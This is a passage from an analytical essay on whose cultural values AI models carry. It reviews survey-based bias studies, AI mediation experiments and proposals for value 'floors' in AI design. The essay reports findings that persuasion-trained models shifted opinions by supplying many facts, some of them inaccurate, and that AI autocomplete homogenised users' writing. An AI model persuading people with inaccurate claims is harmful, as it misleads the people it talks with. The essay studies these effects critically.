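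MacIntyre's account also favours whoever defines the tradition's problems. If all the scholars were men, the courts might have kept failing wives for centuries without a crisis. Women would have to be able to put the problem on the scholars' list. A change that fails the tests also isn't necessarily bad. A woman who becomes a judge because of the tutor may be glad of it. Plenty of people in Norway absorbed their belief in equality in much the same way and couldn't defend it against a clever opponent. Organisers who apply these tests to Kazanistan should also apply them to Norway.

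### The values in current models

Researchers usually measure an AI model's values by comparing its answers to international survey questions with people's answers. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models, using survey data from 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer like a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71–81% of cases. Much of the tilt is therefore a default that users can change, but only if they know about it.

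Asking a model questions in another language does not reliably bring its answers closer to local values. In 2025 Jonathan Rystrøm and colleagues tested Google and OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's models matched local values better when they were better at the language, but OpenAI's did not.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models, including Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*. The Western models kept a bias towards American values, while Chinese developers put more emphasis on data in many languages. Neither group of models did well across cultures, and both under-represented the views of younger people. Fully retraining a model on diverse data preserved cultural differences better than the common method of adjusting it to human ratings.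 The study's human benchmarks came mainly from the United States and China, so the comparison shows little about how either group of models would serve Nigerians or Saudis.

The tilt is also not simply towards individualism. In an earlier study that Liu and colleagues review, models had to choose between two good things. They chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time, but they also chose the community over the individual about 72% of the time.

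Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe about 4,000 political figures and then rated how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with the language of the question and the region where the developer was based. In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States with answers from 21 models. The people differed from one another much more than the models did. A delegate who switched from an American AI adviser to a Chinese one would therefore get a different slant, but perhaps not many more options.

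All these tests used models older than the best ones now available. They also measured what the models answered, not how the models affect the people who use them. A model may answer a survey question about divorce the way a Dutch respondent would and still help a Moroccan wife think through her marriage as a Muslim.

### What AI does to opinions and writing

In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by up to 51%. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. This makes it harder to recognise learning by introspection, since a person who has just heard thirty facts, some of them false, will probably feel that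 she has learned something.

Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha studied a model that, unlike those, wasn't trying to persuade anyone. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces on subjects such as food and festivals, some with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. It tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. With its help, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. This is close to what the Hawkins County parents feared, because the writing changed without anyone arguing that Christmas is better than Diwali.

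The experiment measured what people wrote in one sitting, but not whether they cared less about Diwali afterwards. Hackenburg's team measured opinions on British politics, which people give up more easily than beliefs about what God commands. Neither study followed people from non-liberal traditions through years of daily AI use, which a long reflection would involve. The evidence is strong enough to take the risk of assimilation seriously, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

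### AI as a mediator

Reflection would also happen in groups. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might support, the members ranked and criticised them, and the AI revised the top-ranked one. More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

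Habermas might have had doubts about the name "Habermas Machine", because he wanted people to convince one another, and these participants wrote to a machine and never spoke among themselves. The researchers measured agreement with a statement, but people can come to agree with a statement because its wording has become vague. They also ran the study in a single liberal democracy.

Andrew Konya and colleagues used similar tools in a real conflict. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in a process that combined AI summaries, online discussion and a ranking that favoured statements with support on both sides. At least 84% of the participants on each side accepted the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. The result is impressive given the timing, but everyone involved already worked for peace, so it doesn't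 show how the process would work with people who reject coexistence.

A different method, Moral Graph Elicitation, gathers people's values instead of their views on policies. Edelman and colleagues present it as a model for future work. An AI interviews people about a hard choice, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. It tries to get past slogans to what a person would pay attention to, such as kindness or support. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well.

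Edelman and colleagues list "Follow Biblical teachings" among the ideological statements that a cruder method might collect. For Vicki Frost, that would have been the value itself, and an interviewer who kept asking what lay beneath it would have been teaching her that it must rest on some more basic value. Any assimilation here would come from the method of questioning, before the AI had offered any opinion.

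### The designers' dilemma

Developers can't avoid these problems by making AI reflect the values people already have. A Pew survey of nearly 30,000 Indians, published in 2021, found that 64% thought it very important to stop women in their community from marrying into other castes. Suppose a father asks an AI how to talk his daughter out of marrying a Dalit. If the AI follows the majority and helps him, it helps keep the castes apart, but if it refuses, its designers have overruled a view that most Indians hold.

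Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have no neutral option and should openly choose to override local preferences. Their other examples include violent punishment, which about 80% of the world's young children experience in a given month, and the 67 countries where gay sex is a crime. They propose a minimum standard that no local preference can lower. Under their proposal, an AI should solve the user's problem competently, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Beyond that minimum, it should adapt its language and manners to the user, as well as its advice on matters such as family duty versus independence, where neither side is plainly mistaken.

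Critics call such a floor Western. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part can be tested against something independent of anyone's preferences. The accuracy of a claim, for example, depends on the facts, wherever the speaker comes from.

This works quite well for accuracy but badly for caste. An AI could help the father while staying honest, accurate and within the law, since Indian law doesn't forbid a parent to argue. Kazeev and Phan also say that values such as gender roles have no outside test, and that disagreements which no such test settles belong above the floor. By that rule, keeping women at home might count as a legitimate local preference. To exclude caste segregation, they need a further principle, something like equal standing. That principle is a liberal value, and an openly stated floor should include it.

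Even when people agree on a value, they can mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed descriptions of how AI should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant citing sources, others trusting experts, and others voicing unpopular views. The full range of meanings is probably wider, because the participants were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each. A religious believer, for example, might say that a truthful answer about marriage starts from scripture.

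Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want much more room for such differences. They think AI should help people flourish, and that what counts as flourishing varies between cultures. They also think communities should be able to customise their systems under many separate centres of oversight. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that experts impose on them, and warn that AI built to improve people can easily become paternalistic.

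That is closer to what a non-liberal tradition would ask for, but it doesn't settle whether the user is the individual or the community. The father's community might customise its AI to discourage marriages between castes, while his daughter wants one that helps her leave. Laukkonen and colleagues say that both individuals and communities should keep control, but in this case they can't both have it. If the daughter's choice prevails, the scheme guarantees a minimum of individual freedom after all.

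Both proposals need a floor, and it is better to publish it so that people can see what the designers have ruled out. Kazeev and Phan would let affected communities challenge theirs. That right matters a great deal in a deliberation about values, because without it a company would have answered some of the main questions before the deliberation began.

### Advisers that traditions build for themselves

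A tradition could instead build its own AI. Catholics can already use Magisterium AI, which answers from church documents, and in 2025 the Saudi company Humain released an Arabic chatbot that it presents as suited to Islamic values. MacIntyre's account gives a good reason to build such systems, since they could help believers find and solve problems by their tradition's own standards. Agreement among Catholics, Confucians and secular liberals would also be more informative if they had used separately built advisers than if they had all consulted the same model from California.

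But developers often start from a general model that someone else trained, and its bias may carry over into the adviser they build. A bigger worry is who controls the adviser. Kazanistan's rulers could build one trained without An-Na'im's reading of the Qur'an and present its answers as what Islam teaches. A tradition would need several advisers, including some built by reformers, and its members would need private access to outside ones.

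Such advisers would also make it easier not to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some people will deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest, even with superintelligent advice available. They add that people who start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting may end up further apart, just as walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are far apart after 100 miles.

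They count avoidance as an obstacle to moral progress, and that seems right when the motive is self-interest. Nobody owes patience to a man who won't discuss women judges because he wants to keep his job. Avoidance that protects a person's identity is different. The Hawkins County parents thought that faithfulness included refusing to treat their religion as an open question, and many happily married people feel the same about their marriages. Nobody should have to question her own faith to take part, as long as she accepts Forst's rule against imposing it on others.

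Avoidance would matter less if the deliberation ended in trade instead of agreement. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, environmentalists keep the Earth as it is while utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies. An AI that helped Kazanistan bargain this way would have to understand what its people value and protect them from threats, but it would not need to change their minds.
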